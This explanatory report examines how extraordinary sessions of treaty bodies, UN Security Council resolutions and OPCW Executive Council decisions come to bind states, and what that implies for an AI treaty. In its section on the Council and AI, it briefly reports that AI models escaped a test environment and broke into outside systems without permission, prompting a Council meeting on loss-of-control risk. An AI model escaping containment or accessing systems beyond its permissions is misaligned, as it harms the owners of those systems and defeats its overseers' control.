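# What extraordinary sessions of international bodies can legally decide at once, and what an AI treaty would need

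## How a decision taken at a meeting comes to bind a state

An extraordinary session is a meeting that the members of a treaty or an international organisation hold outside the regular calendar, usually because of a crisis. Some treaties call it a special or emergency session. Governments can often convene one within days, but their decisions may bind nobody, or bind them only months or years later. This is because a state's legal obligations rest on its consent, and sending a delegation to a meeting does not amount to consent. The problem matters when a danger can grow faster than parliaments approve treaties, and a treaty on artificial intelligence would have to deal with dangers of that kind.

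### Consent at the time, and consent in advance

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules for how states make and change treaties. It codifies customary law, according to LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a guide from the International Trade Centre, so most of its rules also apply to states that never joined it. A treaty in force binds its parties (Article 26) but creates no obligations for other states without their consent (Article 34).

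When two-thirds of the states at a conference vote for a treaty under Article 9, they adopt it, which fixes the wording but does not count as consent to be bound. Each state must then consent separately, by one of the means listed in Article 11: signature, an exchange of documents, ratification or a similar formal act, or "any other means if so agreed". Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound, usually given after approval at home, and it is the step that takes months.

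However, the Convention does not make ratification compulsory. Under Article 12, a signature is enough if the treaty says so. Article 7 allows heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers to sign without special written authority, and Article 24 lets the treaty set its own date of entry into force (the date from which legal obligations exist). Four foreign ministers at an emergency summit could in principle sign an agreement that bound their states the same day. It would bind no other state, and in many countries the constitution would require domestic approval first. So the delay comes mostly from domestic approval and the number of states that must consent, and much less from the law of treaties.

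States can also consent in advance, through a treaty that sets up a body and gives it power to take decisions that bind them on matters nobody can yet foresee. Sarooshi (2003), in *Some Preliminary Remarks on the Conferral by States of Powers*, points out that a state confers such a power only when it ratifies the founding treaty. After that, the body can act without asking national parliaments for approval again. The UN Security Council is the best-known example.

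According to Sarooshi, whether a state must obey an organisation when it uses a power the state conferred on it, and whether the state can take that power back, depends on the kind of conferral. A treaty might set up a council and tell it to respond to emergencies, and so entitle it to investigate, warn and spend money, without obliging any government to do anything. The council's decisions would bind states only if they had promised in a clause to comply.

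States rarely make promises of this kind, at least about changes to the treaty's own rules. Bélanger and Morin, in *Treaty amendment procedures*, examined 691 environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015 and found 491 procedures for changing the text or the annexes. Only 30 of these, about 6 per cent, allow a majority to change the rules for every member, with no right to stay in under the old ones. Only 16 could bind a state that objects and does not leave. More than half of the 491 give every state a veto over a change's adoption, its entry into force, or both. Procedures with the strongest veto are also more common in treaties that include the United States or Russia. Governments might bargain differently over AI than over the environment, but the same large powers would be involved.

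### What a meeting can produce

States must carry out a binding decision because they accepted a treaty that gave the deciding body the power to bind them. When the body makes a recommendation, it asks states to act but does not oblige them to. *The Legal Status and Influence of Decisions of International Organizations* (Wessel and Blockmans, 2014) describes the decisions of international organisations as often recommendations and only sometimes binding.

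A document's title does not reliably show whether it is legally binding. A conference can adopt a text headed "Decision" by consensus without placing a legal obligation on any state. In August 2025 the Institute of International Law, a body of international lawyers, adopted *Status and Functions of the Conferences or Meetings of Parties* (2025), a resolution on the regular meetings of states that belong to environmental treaties. Under the resolution, the legal effect of decisions taken at these meetings can be established only case by case, because the meetings' powers differ from treaty to treaty.

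Consent can still turn a recommendation into an obligation. The UN's economic sanctions on Rhodesia did not bind West Germany, which was not yet a member. West Germany notified the Secretary-General that it would support them anyway, and Frowein (1989) argues in *The Internal and External Effects of Resolutions by International Organizations* that this declaration created a legal obligation. States can also consent in advance, by treaty. As Wessel and Blockmans note, many treaties refer to generally accepted international standards, and such a reference can in effect make other bodies' advisory codes and guidelines binding.

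InforMEA's *Environmental Governance*, a glossary entry on environmental treaties, defines an amendment as an alteration to the treaty text that needs the same formalities as the original treaty. Article 39 of the Vienna Convention has roughly the same effect. It lets parties amend a treaty by agreement and applies the rules for making treaties to that agreement. Article 40 adds two safeguards. Every contracting state must receive notice of the proposal and may take part in deciding on it, so a few states cannot quickly meet and amend the treaty for everyone. The amendment also does not bind a party that does not join it.

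A treaty can replace all these default rules. The defaults are slow, because under Article 24 a new agreement enters into force only once all the negotiating states have consented. Many treaties therefore let an amendment enter into force once a fraction of the parties, such as two-thirds, have accepted it. This is faster, but it divides the members into those bound by the amendment and those not. By the count in *Treaty amendment procedures*, the parties to the Stockholm Convention, which restricts long-lived toxic chemicals, had added 20 substances to the original list of 12. China had accepted 11 of the additions, India eight and Australia none. In an emergency, the state that does not accept an amendment may well be the one whose conduct caused the alarm.

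Under tacit acceptance, a state must act to reject a change rather than to accept it. The change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object, or it takes effect for every state that does not object. The Vienna Convention has no general article on tacit acceptance, but Article 11 leaves room for it by allowing consent by "other means", and Article 20 contains a small example. When a state joins a treaty with a reservation (a statement that excludes or modifies part of the treaty for that state), any other state that does not object within twelve months normally counts as having accepted the reservation. Silence has this effect because the states agreed beforehand that it would. In a crisis, tacit acceptance has the advantage of a known date, whereas nobody can say when the last parliament needed for ratification will vote.

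Provisional application is faster still. Under Article 25, states can apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Article 39 extends this to amendments. The parties could start on the day of the meeting. But unless they have agreed otherwise, a state can end its provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. Provisional application may therefore be enough for willing states that want to keep to agreed terms while their parliaments deliberate, but it does little to bind a government that wants to get out.

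Besides deciding what states must do, a meeting can instruct the organisation itself, which largely avoids the problem of consent. Frowein explains that resolutions bind an organisation's officials much as orders from superiors bind civil servants, and they also bind its subordinate organs. So an extraordinary session can immediately tell the secretariat to open an inquiry, move money or send inspectors. Whether a state must let the inspectors in still depends on that state's consent.

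### What the word "extraordinary" changes

An extraordinary session normally differs from a regular one only in its date, so a body that can only make recommendations at its regular sessions can do no more at an extraordinary one. CITES (1973), the treaty on international trade in endangered species, is typical. One-third of the parties can demand an extraordinary meeting at any time by written request, and the treaty gives a single list of what the parties may do at their meetings, "whether regular or extraordinary".

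Notice periods usually apply to extraordinary sessions too. Under CITES, a party must submit any proposal to change the main lists of protected species at least 150 days before the meeting, according to a factsheet by SPREP (2025), the Pacific islands' environment programme. If the parties met next week, they could not add a newly threatened species to those lists, though they could review how the treaty was working and give the secretariat instructions.

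Some extraordinary meetings do have a special power, and CITES provides for one. To amend the text of the treaty itself, as opposed to its species lists, the parties hold an extraordinary meeting that one-third of them have requested for that purpose. An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, and every party must have the proposed wording 90 days before the meeting. The meeting is "extraordinary" because it has a special purpose, and the notice period means it is not an emergency procedure.

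A body facing a catastrophe may have some powers that its founding treaty does not mention. The International Court of Justice, in an opinion that Sarooshi quotes, accepted that organisations can hold such "implied" powers where they need them to achieve their objectives. Arsanjani, in *Are there Limits to the Dynamic Interpretation of the Constitution and Statutes*, goes further, arguing that UN bodies interpret their founding treaties every day with hardly any outside control, and that some of their readings amount to informal amendments. They have good reason to work this way, because a formal amendment of the UN Charter needs ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Arsanjani thinks this is close to impossible for any change that affects the members' rights and duties.

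A power that depends on a stretched reading of a treaty is unreliable in an emergency, however. As Frowein observes, no procedure exists for settling whether a UN act is valid, and states that consider one unlawful may refuse to comply. Some states refused to pay for peacekeeping operations on these grounds, and they did not accept the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on the expenses. If an emergency order rests on a disputed reading, the government it targets will probably ignore it, and only governments that already agreed with it will comply.

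### Counting the delay

The time between a dangerous event and a change in what people actually do is a sum of five parts:

time to detect + time to convene + time to decide + legal delay before entry into force + time to implement at home

Diplomats in a crisis concentrate on the second and third terms, which they control, but these can matter very little. Suppose 60 states have a treaty that bans training AI models above a set threshold of computation. A model trained just below the threshold turns out to be dangerous, and governments learn of it after 15 days. The parties meet three days later and take two days to agree on a lower threshold. But the threshold is in the treaty text, so lowering it requires an amendment, which two-thirds of the parties must ratify. The fortieth ratification arrives after 530 days. After a 90-day waiting period, regulators in each country take another 90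 days to write the new limit into their own rules.

Suppose instead that the states had given a 15-member executive council (a standing body that acts between meetings of all the members) the power to lower the threshold, with the change taking effect after a week.

| | Amendment | Power given in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | All 60 parties | Council of 15 |
| By what vote | Two-thirds | Two-thirds |
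| Who is bound | Only parties that ratify | All 60 parties |
| Detect | 15 days | 15 days |
| Convene | 3 days | 3 days |
| Decide | 2 days | 2 days |
| Legal delay | 620 days | 7 days |
| Implement at home | 90 days | 90 days |
| After how long | 730 days | 117 days |

On the amendment route, the new rule applies after two years, of which convening and deciding take five days. Meeting the same morning would have saved three of the 730 days. Even after two years, up to 20 of the 60 states are not bound by the lower threshold. On the council route, there is almost no legal delay, and most of the remaining delay is domestic. If every party already had a law applying the council's threshold to developers within five days, the total would fall from 117 days to 32.

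The sum is a simplification. Its terms can overlap, since a government may draft its regulations while it waits for others to ratify. Provisional application can remove the legal delay for states that agree to it, and notice periods like those in CITES lengthen the time to convene. The sum still shows which stages take time, and the table's headings list the four things one has to know about any legal route: who decides, by what vote, who is bound, and after how long.

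The third of these is easy to neglect when the focus is on speed. The council in the example can act quickly because 45 states without a seat on it agreed, before any crisis, that its 15 members could tighten the rules for them. Getting those 45 states to agree would have been the hard part of the negotiation, and the record of environmental treaties suggests that the most powerful states would have been among the hardest to persuade.

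## Orders of the UN Security Council

The UN Security Council is a real counterpart to the 15-member council in the example above. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that the General Assembly elects for two years. Every UN member accepted the United Nations Charter of 1945 on joining, so the council's decisions bind all 193 of them, normally as soon as it votes.

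### How the Council gives an order

Article 28 of the Charter requires the Council to function continuously, and each member must keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times. Any UN member can bring a dangerous situation to the Council under Article 35, and the Secretary-General can do so under Article 99. The Council has almost none of the notice periods that slow down other bodies, and it has met in the middle of the night.

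Most of the Security Council's orders rest on Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Under Article 39, the Council must first determine that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". The Charter defines none of these terms, which gives the Council wide discretion. It can then make either a recommendation or a decision. Article 40 covers provisional measures, such as a ceasefire, to keep the situation from getting worse. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, and Article 42 covers armed force. States never concluded the agreements that were meant to make troops available to the Council, so in practice it authorises willing states to fight but does not order any state to do so.

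Article 41 is the important provision for most emergencies. It mentions cutting economic relations, transport and communications, but only as examples. According to Arsanjani, the Council has also used it to set up international criminal tribunals and a compensation commission, and to place territories under temporary administration.

Three other articles give the measures their legal force. In Article 25, the members agree to "accept and carry out" the Council's decisions. Article 48 lets the Council choose whether all members or only some must act, and obliges them to act both directly and through the international agencies they belong to. Under Article 103, Charter obligations prevail over those under any other treaty. Libya tested this in 1992, when the Council ordered it to hand over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie. Libya argued that an aviation treaty allowed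 it to try them itself. The International Court of Justice refused to protect Libya from the order because, in the court's preliminary view, the duty to obey the Council overrode any right under the treaty.

The difficulty is getting the votes. Under Article 27, a decision on anything but procedure needs nine of the 15 votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gives each permanent member a veto. Read literally, the phrase requires all five to vote yes, but the Council has long let resolutions pass when a permanent member abstains. In December 2026, for instance, it adopted a resolution on hospitals in war zones while the United States and Russia abstained (Massoud, *UN adopts resolution to protect hospitals in war zones*, 2026).

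Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only when the Council is acting under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, or under one paragraph on regional arrangements. A permanent member can therefore veto Chapter VII measures against itself. UN members cannot change these rules quickly. The amendment that raised the required majority from seven votes to nine, as part of enlarging the Council, was adopted in December 1963 and entered into force in August 1965.

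### Telling an order from an appeal

Many Council resolutions impose no obligations, and a single resolution can contain both orders and appeals. The verb is the first clue to which is which. "Decides that all States shall" introduces an order, and "demands" usually does too. "Urges", "invites" and "recommends" introduce appeals. "Calls upon" normally introduces an appeal, but the Charter uses the phrase in both senses. Under Article 33 the Council calls upon states to settle their disputes peacefully, which leaves them free to choose how. Under Article 41 it may call upon them to apply sanctions it has decided on.

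The leading authority on the question is the International Court of Justice's *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971). South Africa had governed the territory under a League of Nations mandate. The General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed. In 1969 the Council called upon South Africa to withdraw, and later set a deadline of 4 October that year. In resolution 276 of January 1970, the Council declared South Africa's presence illegal and called upon all states to refrain from dealings with South Africa inconsistent with that declaration. None of these resolutions rested expressly on Chapter VII. The Council then asked the Court what the legal consequences were for states.

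The Court rejected the argument, still often repeated, that Article 25 covers only enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Article 25 refers to the Council's decisions without any such limit, and it is in Chapter V, among the Council's general functions and powers. The Court added that Article 25 would be superfluous if it applied only to enforcement, since Articles 48 and 49 already make enforcement decisions binding.

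A second argument was that the resolutions merely exhorted. The Court answered with a test that lawyers still use. Whether the Council has used its power to bind depends, case by case, on:

- the terms of the resolution
- the discussions that led to it
- the Charter provisions it invokes
- any other circumstances that help to show its legal consequences

Applying this, the International Court of Justice noted that one of the 1969 resolutions had expressly recalled the members' obligations under Article 25. It concluded that the paragraph beginning "Calls upon all States" bound all UN members, including those without a Council seat and Council members that had voted against it. Four of the 15 judges voted against the finding that other states had these duties. The Council has since acted on the same view as the Court. Resolution 2118 of September 2013 obliged Syria to carry out a decision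 of the chemical weapons Executive Council, and it recalled Article 25 without invoking Chapter VII.

The test is more useful to judges reviewing a resolution later than to governments that must act quickly. A state that wants to avoid a duty can usually find something in the discussions to support its reading. If the Council wants states to obey within days, it is much safer to write "decides" and cite Chapter VII, as it normally does. Even then, states may not obey. South Africa remained in Namibia until 1990, almost two decades after the Court told it to leave immediately.

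### Iraq, 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait in the early hours of 2 August 1990. Less than half a day later, the Council adopted resolution 660 by 14 votes to none, with Yemen not taking part. The Council found a breach of international peace and security, cited Articles 39 and 40, and demanded that Iraq withdraw its forces immediately and unconditionally.

Iraq did not comply. On 6 August the Council adopted resolution 661 by 13 votes to none, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. This time it addressed all states, requiring them to prevent imports from Iraq and occupied Kuwait, stop their own nationals from promoting that trade, and withhold funds, with exceptions for medical supplies and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. These duties applied despite any existing contracts or licences. The Council also set up a committee of its own members to monitor compliance.

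The worldwide embargo came four days after the invasion and took legal effect as soon as the Council voted. Negotiating an embargo treaty among the same states would have taken years. The resolution bound only states, but it required them to make their companies comply, which is how the Council reaches private firms. Governments still had to write rules that customs officers and banks could apply, and courts have since struck down some national and European measures that implemented later sanctions.

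The embargo cut off most of Iraq's trade but did not get Iraq's army out of Kuwait. A military coalition drove it out in February 1991, after the Council had authorised force. The Council also had unusual advantages in this case, because the facts were plain, a single government was responsible, and the Cold War was ending, so no permanent member wanted to protect Iraq.

### Terrorism, 2001, and the Council as legislature

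Resolution 1373 went much further. The Council adopted it unanimously on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, at a meeting that lasted about five minutes. The resolution named no country and had no end date. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council declared that any act of international terrorism threatens international peace and security, and decided that all states shall make it a crime to finance terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets without delay and deny them safe haven. In a separate paragraph, the Council only "called upon" states to exchange information and join the existing treaties against terrorism.

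One of those treaties, the 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism, needed 22 ratifications to enter into force and had four in September 2001. That month, the Council immediately imposed some of the convention's main duties on all 189 states then in the UN, including those that had never signed it. Anyone designing a fast procedure will find this power attractive, but it is also what critics object to.

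They object that the Council is supposed to act like a police force. States gave it power to deal with particular threats, such as one country's invasion of another, but kept the power to make general rules, which they exercise by negotiating treaties and deciding whether to join. If 15 governments can write permanent criminal law for everyone, the other 178 lose that choice, and five of the 15 can never have a rule imposed on them. India and Pakistan raised such concerns in 2004, when the Council was drafting resolution 1540, which obliges all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups.

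Defenders reply that the Charter contains no such restriction. Article 39 covers "any threat to the peace", and a threat can come from a worldwide network as well as from a state. Article 41 leaves the choice of measures to the Council. Defenders can also point out that Pakistan, which then had a seat on the Council, voted for resolution 1540 in the end, and that every UN member eventually reported to the Council on how it was carrying out resolution 1373. This conduct matters legally because, by Arsanjani's account, a reading of the Charter that the members generally accept becomes authoritative even if some disagree.

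With so little outside control over such readings, the defenders' legal case would be hard to beat in practice.

The practice has also been narrow. Both resolutions passed unanimously and targeted private groups that no permanent member wanted to defend. Resolution 1540 does not restrict the permanent members' nuclear arsenals. The Council has never imposed general duties that restrained something those five governments or their own companies were doing.

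General orders also tend to last. The counter-terrorism system that resolution 1373 created was still operating 25 years later, when the Council met to discuss militants' use of AI and drones, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

### Reversing the veto: the Iran snapback

Since a permanent member can veto new sanctions, states that lift existing ones may be unable to restore them. In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers (the five permanent members and Germany) to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Western governments feared that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto the return of the UN measures. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015, solved this problem with a procedure called snapback.

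Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, or the old sanctions would return automatically. A single Western permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notification on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before resolution 2231 was due to expire. Iran had by then enriched uranium to 60 per cent, against a limit of 3.67 per cent in the deal. The votes went like this:

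| Date (2025) | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September | Continue the sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 26 September | Extend resolution 2231 by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 |

Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia cast the four votes in favour both times, and the sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September. The Western states did not need their vetoes, because neither proposal came near the required nine votes. Under the ordinary rules, however, a Russian or Chinese veto would have blocked the sanctions even if nine members had voted for them. The return of sanctions changed Iran's legal obligations. Resolution 2231 had only called upon Iran not to work on missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons, and even that appeal had lapsed in 2023. The restored resolution 1929 of 2010 decided that Iran "shall not" do such work.

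Russia and China argued that the notification was void and that resolution 2231 expired as scheduled on 18 October 2025. They said the three European states had skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure and had lost the right to complain by breaking their own commitments, including by keeping sanctions they had promised to lift in 2023. The Europeans replied that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's breaches came first.

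The United States had faced a similar problem in August 2020, when it tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members disputed its right to do so, and almost everyone ignored the result. The 2025 attempt had much wider support and a better legal basis. But an automatic procedure still depends on someone deciding whether its conditions are met, and resolution 2231 named nobody to make that decision. So two of the states whose trade with Iran mattered most could treat the sanctions as non-existent.

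### The Council and AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, which Britain chaired, and its second in December 2024, which the United States initiated, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). South Korea arranged a high-level debate in September 2025. These meetings dealt with AI and security in general.

The meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of human control, as Stanciuc noted in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). France called the meeting while it held the Council's monthly presidency. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained why in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). In July, OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face,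 a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models had also entered outside systems without permission. Barrot said such models were a very real threat and serious enough for the Council to take up.

The heads of all three companies and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for common testing standards, incident reporting and international agreements, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The governments disagreed more. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reported in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist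 scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls, 尚 and 谭 wrote in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). China favoured shared global governance but also used the meeting to attack "digital hegemony", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

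The meeting was a briefing and placed no duty on any state or developer. The Council returned to the subject on 24 November, when Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). According to Massoud, the December resolution on hospitals was the Council's first on the humanitarian effects of new military technology. It concerns the conduct of war and does not address what companies may train or release.

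Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council would have to decide whether an AI danger is a threat to the peace. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from the Center on International Cooperation, calls the implications of AI for that article "underdeveloped". It notes that the Council's founders had identifiable actors and attributable conduct in mind, whereas it is often hard to tell who is responsible for what an AI system does.

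Earlier cases suggest that the law would not be the main obstacle. In September 2014 the Council unanimously found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security, so a threat need not be intentional or come from a government. An AI system attacking hospitals or power grids in several countries would fit Article 39 at least as well. A planned training run that had not yet harmed anyone would be harder to fit, but a threat is by definition something that has not fully happened, and resolution 1540 deals with weapons that terrorists might one day acquire.

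However, the Ebola resolution contained appeals but no orders to states about the outbreak. On Covid-19, the Council took 16 weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic to adopt its first resolution, largely because China and the United States disagreed over whether to mention that organisation. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft on climate change and security that had 12 votes in favour.

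The United States and China lead in building dangerous AI models, and either could veto a Security Council order to pause the training of such models, even if the model in question were its own. Judging by the positions governments took in September 2026, the United States would probably have vetoed such an order.

This could change quickly if the United States and China agreed on something first. The Center on International Cooperation notes that they already have a narrow deal on AI incidents. In 2015 the Council endorsed the Iran agreement six days after negotiators finished it, and it could make a US-Chinese agreement on AI binding on every other UN member just as fast.

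## Decisions of the chemical weapons Executive Council

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans these weapons and obliges its members to destroy any they have. No state has a veto in the OPCW's Executive Council. On 27 September 2013 the council gave Syria, which had signed up to the treaty 13 days earlier, about nine months to give up its entire chemical arsenal. Inspectors were in Damascus four days later. However, the council has few powers to bind a state, and the Syrian timetable depended on much more than its vote.

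### What the Executive Council may do

Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference of all member states elects 41 of them to the Executive Council for two-year terms. Sixteen of the seats normally go to the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions. Decisions on matters of substance need the votes of two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Executive Council can meet as often as it needs to.

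For roughly its first 15 years, the Executive Council hardly ever voted. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) explains that members wanted consensus and put off decisions when they could not reach it. This was a poor habit for a body that has to deal with suspected breaches, and the treaty had given the Council majority voting for that reason.

If the Executive Council doubts a state's compliance, it consults that state and may "request" that it fix the problem within a set time. It can then inform all members, bring the matter to the Conference, or recommend measures to the Conference. In cases of "particular gravity and urgency", it must bring the matter directly to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

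The Executive Council has no general power to punish a state. Only the Conference can use the penalties in Article XII of the Convention, though the Council can call a special session of the Conference, normally within 30 days. If a state ignores the Council's request to fix a compliance problem, the Conference may restrict or suspend that state's rights under the treaty, but no body can expel a member. If a breach could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures such as sanctions, but it cannot order them.

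The Executive Council can bind states only on subjects that the treaty names. The relevant ones here are challenge inspections, which one member can demand of another at short notice, and late joiners. The original members had ten years from 1997 to destroy their weapons. Under Articles IV(8) and V(10) of the Convention (1993), a state that joins after that period must destroy its weapons and production facilities "as soon as possible". The Council determines the procedures for "stringent verification" and the order of destruction, which the treaty defines as its rate and sequence.

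The OPCW has been lenient with its most powerful members. Russia and the United States had until 29 April 2012 to finish destroying their stockpiles, and the treaty allowed no further extension. When it became clear that both would miss the deadline, the members negotiated for more than a year and agreed that the late states would set their own timeline, report regularly and receive visits from the Executive Council. The decision did not mention Article XII. Trapp thinks mentioning it would have harmed cooperation. He is probably right, but it is hard to imagine the members using the article's penalties against either state.

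### Thirteen days in September 2013

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria in response. On 9 September a reporter asked the American Secretary of State, John Kerry, whether Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could do anything to prevent the bombing. Kerry replied that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but that Assad wasn't about to do it. By Kerry's account, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, called him within an hour and a half to propose trying the idea.

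On 14 September Kerry and Lavrov announced a Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons, and the same day Syria deposited its accession to the Convention. Hayashi (2018) explains in *Benefits of a Legally Non-Binding Agreement* that the Framework was not a treaty. Nobody signed it, the main text avoids the verb "agree", and much of it records what the two governments expected or believed. It therefore needed no ratification. It could also set out what Syria had to do, whereas a treaty between Russia and the United States could not have bound Syria without Syria's written acceptance.

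The two governments left the legal work to international bodies, promising to submit a draft decision to the Executive Council within days and to work for a Security Council resolution to reinforce it. An annex to the Framework listed the treaty provisions on which the decision should be based, Articles IV(8) and V(10).

The Executive Council adopted the decision at 12:38 a.m. in The Hague, and an OPCW spokesman called it "effective immediately", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chemical watchdog adopts Syrian disarmament plan*. About an hour and a half later, when it was still the evening of 27 September in New York, the Security Council opened its *7038th meeting* (2013), where it adopted resolution 2118 by 15 votes to none and annexed the decision to it.

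In its 2013 decision *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons*, the Executive Council ordered Syria to give further details of its weapons within seven days and a full declaration within 30 days. Syria had to destroy its production equipment by 1 November and eliminate everything else in the first half of 2014. It also had to let inspectors into "any and all sites". If the OPCW's Director-General reported delay or a lack of cooperation, the Executive Council would meet within 24 hours to consider going to the Security Council.

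The decision ends by saying that it creates no precedent. *Draft decision of the OPCW Executive Council on Syrian CW destruction* (2013), which the disarmament blog The Trench published earlier that day, has no such clause, so the members seem to have added it late. Presumably some did not want to face the same procedure later.

The first inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, as the Director-General told the Executive Council in a *Statement* (2013) two days later. The Convention did not enter into force for Syria until 14 October. The inspectors arrived 41 days after the attack, and none of that time was due to legal delay. The Framework was agreed after 24 days, the two votes came 13 days later, and the inspectors arrived four days after that.

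### Which law made the timetable binding

Syria's duties rested on four legal supports, which took effect at different times.

| Legal support | Effective from | What it added | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accession to the Convention | 14 October 2013 | Duty to destroy all chemical weapons as soon as possible | No dates for destruction |
| Provisional application | 14 September 2013 | The same duties a month earlier | Rested on other states' silence |
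| Executive Council's power over late joiners | 27 September 2013, or 14 October on a stricter view | Dates and inspection rules | Syria was not yet a full member on 27 September |
| Resolution 2118 | 27 September 2013 | Duty to comply with the whole decision | Any penalty required a new vote, open to veto |

With accession alone, Syria's first declaration would not have been due until 13 November, 30 days after the Convention entered into force for it, and Syria could have argued for years about what "as soon as possible" meant during a civil war.

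Provisional application closed the one-month gap. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no clause that allows it, so the other parties had to agree to it. Syria declared that it would apply the treaty provisionally, the UN notified every party, and none objected. The Executive Council took the lack of objections into account and treated the treaty as having "immediate effect" for Syria. In his *Statement on Executive Council Decision on Destruction of Syria Chemical Weapons* (2013), made on the night of the vote, the Director-General gave this as the reason inspectors could start early.

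The Executive Council set the dates under its power over states that join the treaty late. That power covers the order of destruction, which includes its rate, so it readily covers a timetable. It less clearly covers access to "any and all sites", because the treaty's routine inspections deal with sites that a state has declared. Hayashi also doubts whether the decision bound Syria by itself, because Syria became a member only in October, and quotes the lawyer Masahiko Asada's view that it was "not necessarily binding in itself".

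The Security Council removed the doubt in the sixth paragraph of Resolution 2118, where it decided that Syria "shall comply with all aspects" of the Executive Council's decision. Trapp describes the resolution as adopted under Chapter VII, but Lavrov denied this at the meeting. On the reasoning of the Namibia opinion, Syria had to comply either way. In the debate, Kerry called the resolution legally binding, and Lavrov's objection was to automatic enforcement.

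From 27 September, Syria was bound by the timetable because the Security Council had ordered it to comply. From 14 October, the Convention could provide most of the legal basis. The Executive Council set the detailed dates on 15 November in *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013). Syria was a full member by then, so the objection about membership does not apply to that decision, and the Council's power over states that join late was probably enough to make it binding.

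The Security Council also authorised the transfer of Syria's chemical weapons abroad, which the Executive Council could not do. Syria said it needed its chemicals destroyed abroad, but the Convention forbids members to transfer chemical weapons to anyone. Resolution 2118 authorised UN members to acquire, transport and destroy the Syrian weapons, and by Trapp's account it took precedence over the Convention. Without it, the governments that offered ships and destruction plants would have had to argue that the duty to destroy the weapons overrode the ban on transferring them.

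### What Syria gave up and what it kept

Syria met the early deadlines and missed several of the later ones.

| Step | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections begin | 1 October 2013 | Team arrived that day |
| Full declaration | 27 October 2013 | Syria submitted it on 23 October |
| OPCW inspects all declared sites | 27 October 2013 | Inspectors reached 21 of 23; the other two were too dangerous |
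| Syria destroys production equipment | 1 November 2013 | Finished by 31 October |
| Most dangerous chemicals leave Syria | 31 December 2013 | First shipment left on 7 January 2014 |
| All other declared chemicals leave Syria | 5 February 2014 | Last shipment left on 23 June 2014 |
| Destruction of all declared chemicals | 30 June 2014 | An American ship neutralised the most dangerous by August 2014; plants on land finished the rest in January 2016 |

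Judged by the declared stockpile, the plan was a success. By the middle of 2014, Syria had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals during a civil war. Russia and the United States, which were at peace and had far more money but also much larger stockpiles, had missed a deadline set for 15 years after the treaty entered into force.

But the declaration was false. Syria admitted in 2014 that it had left out a facility for making ricin, a poison, and inspectors kept finding other gaps. New reports of chemical attacks also emerged that year. In response, the Director-General set up two teams, one to establish the facts of the attacks and one to check the declaration. He agreed the arrangements with Syria, and the Executive Council endorsed them afterwards. More than 11 years after the first declaration, the OPCW told the United Nations that it still could not regard Syria's declaration as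 accurate and complete.

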